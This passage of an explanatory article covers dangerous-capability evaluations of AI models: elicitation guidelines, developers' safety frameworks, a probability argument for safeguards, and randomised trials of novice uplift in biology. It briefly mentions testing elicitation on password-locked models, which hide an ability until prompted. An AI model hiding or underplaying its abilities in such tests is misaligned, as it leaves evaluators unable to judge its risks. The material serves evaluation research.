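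METR designed these rules to favour high scores, which makes sense when underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake. It calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines also suggest trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which would give testers some idea of how often the procedure misses an ability.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a similar checklist for the institute's staff, which includes a baseline, a pilot study and a report of both negative and positive results. AISI also matches the elicitation to the attackers it is worried about, since they differ in expertise, computing power and skill with prompts.

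Developers' frameworks partly accept that failures are weak evidence. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that after a few days of testing its Astra model, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review, which could let outsiders judge whether a low score came from weak elicitation.

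A developer can act without being certain that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that missing the ability would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above about 1%. In the example with an 80% chance of detection, one failed test leaves the probability at 17%, well above that threshold. Three failed tests would lower it to 0.8%, but only if they used methods that miss different things.

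### What ordinary users can get

Tests run by experts can also make a model look more useful than it is to most people. A specialist can write a precise prompt, notice a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question, but a beginner may not be able to do any of these.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters didn't limit their answers.

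Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

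The participants may have got less help from the models than they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial's main result is a failure to detect an effect, so it needs the same caution as a failed proof attempt. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger.

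Beginners gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies may have had different results because laboratory work requires manual skills, but their tasks and participants also differed, so neither result can be substituted for the other. Neither study measures what an expert could do with the same model.

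The right test depends on whose use of the model matters:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How often does this prompt work? | Many runs of that prompt |
| Will a rare answer turn up among many similar requests? | A forecast from a sample of those requests |
| What could an expert get from a public chat service? | The best known prompts and tools, with a large budget |
| What could someone with a copy of the weights get? | The same, plus fine-tuning |
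| What can beginners achieve with the model? | A randomised trial with beginners |

What beginners can get a model to do can change after release, even if the model doesn't. Once an expert finds a prompt that works and posts it online, a beginner can paste it into a new conversation.
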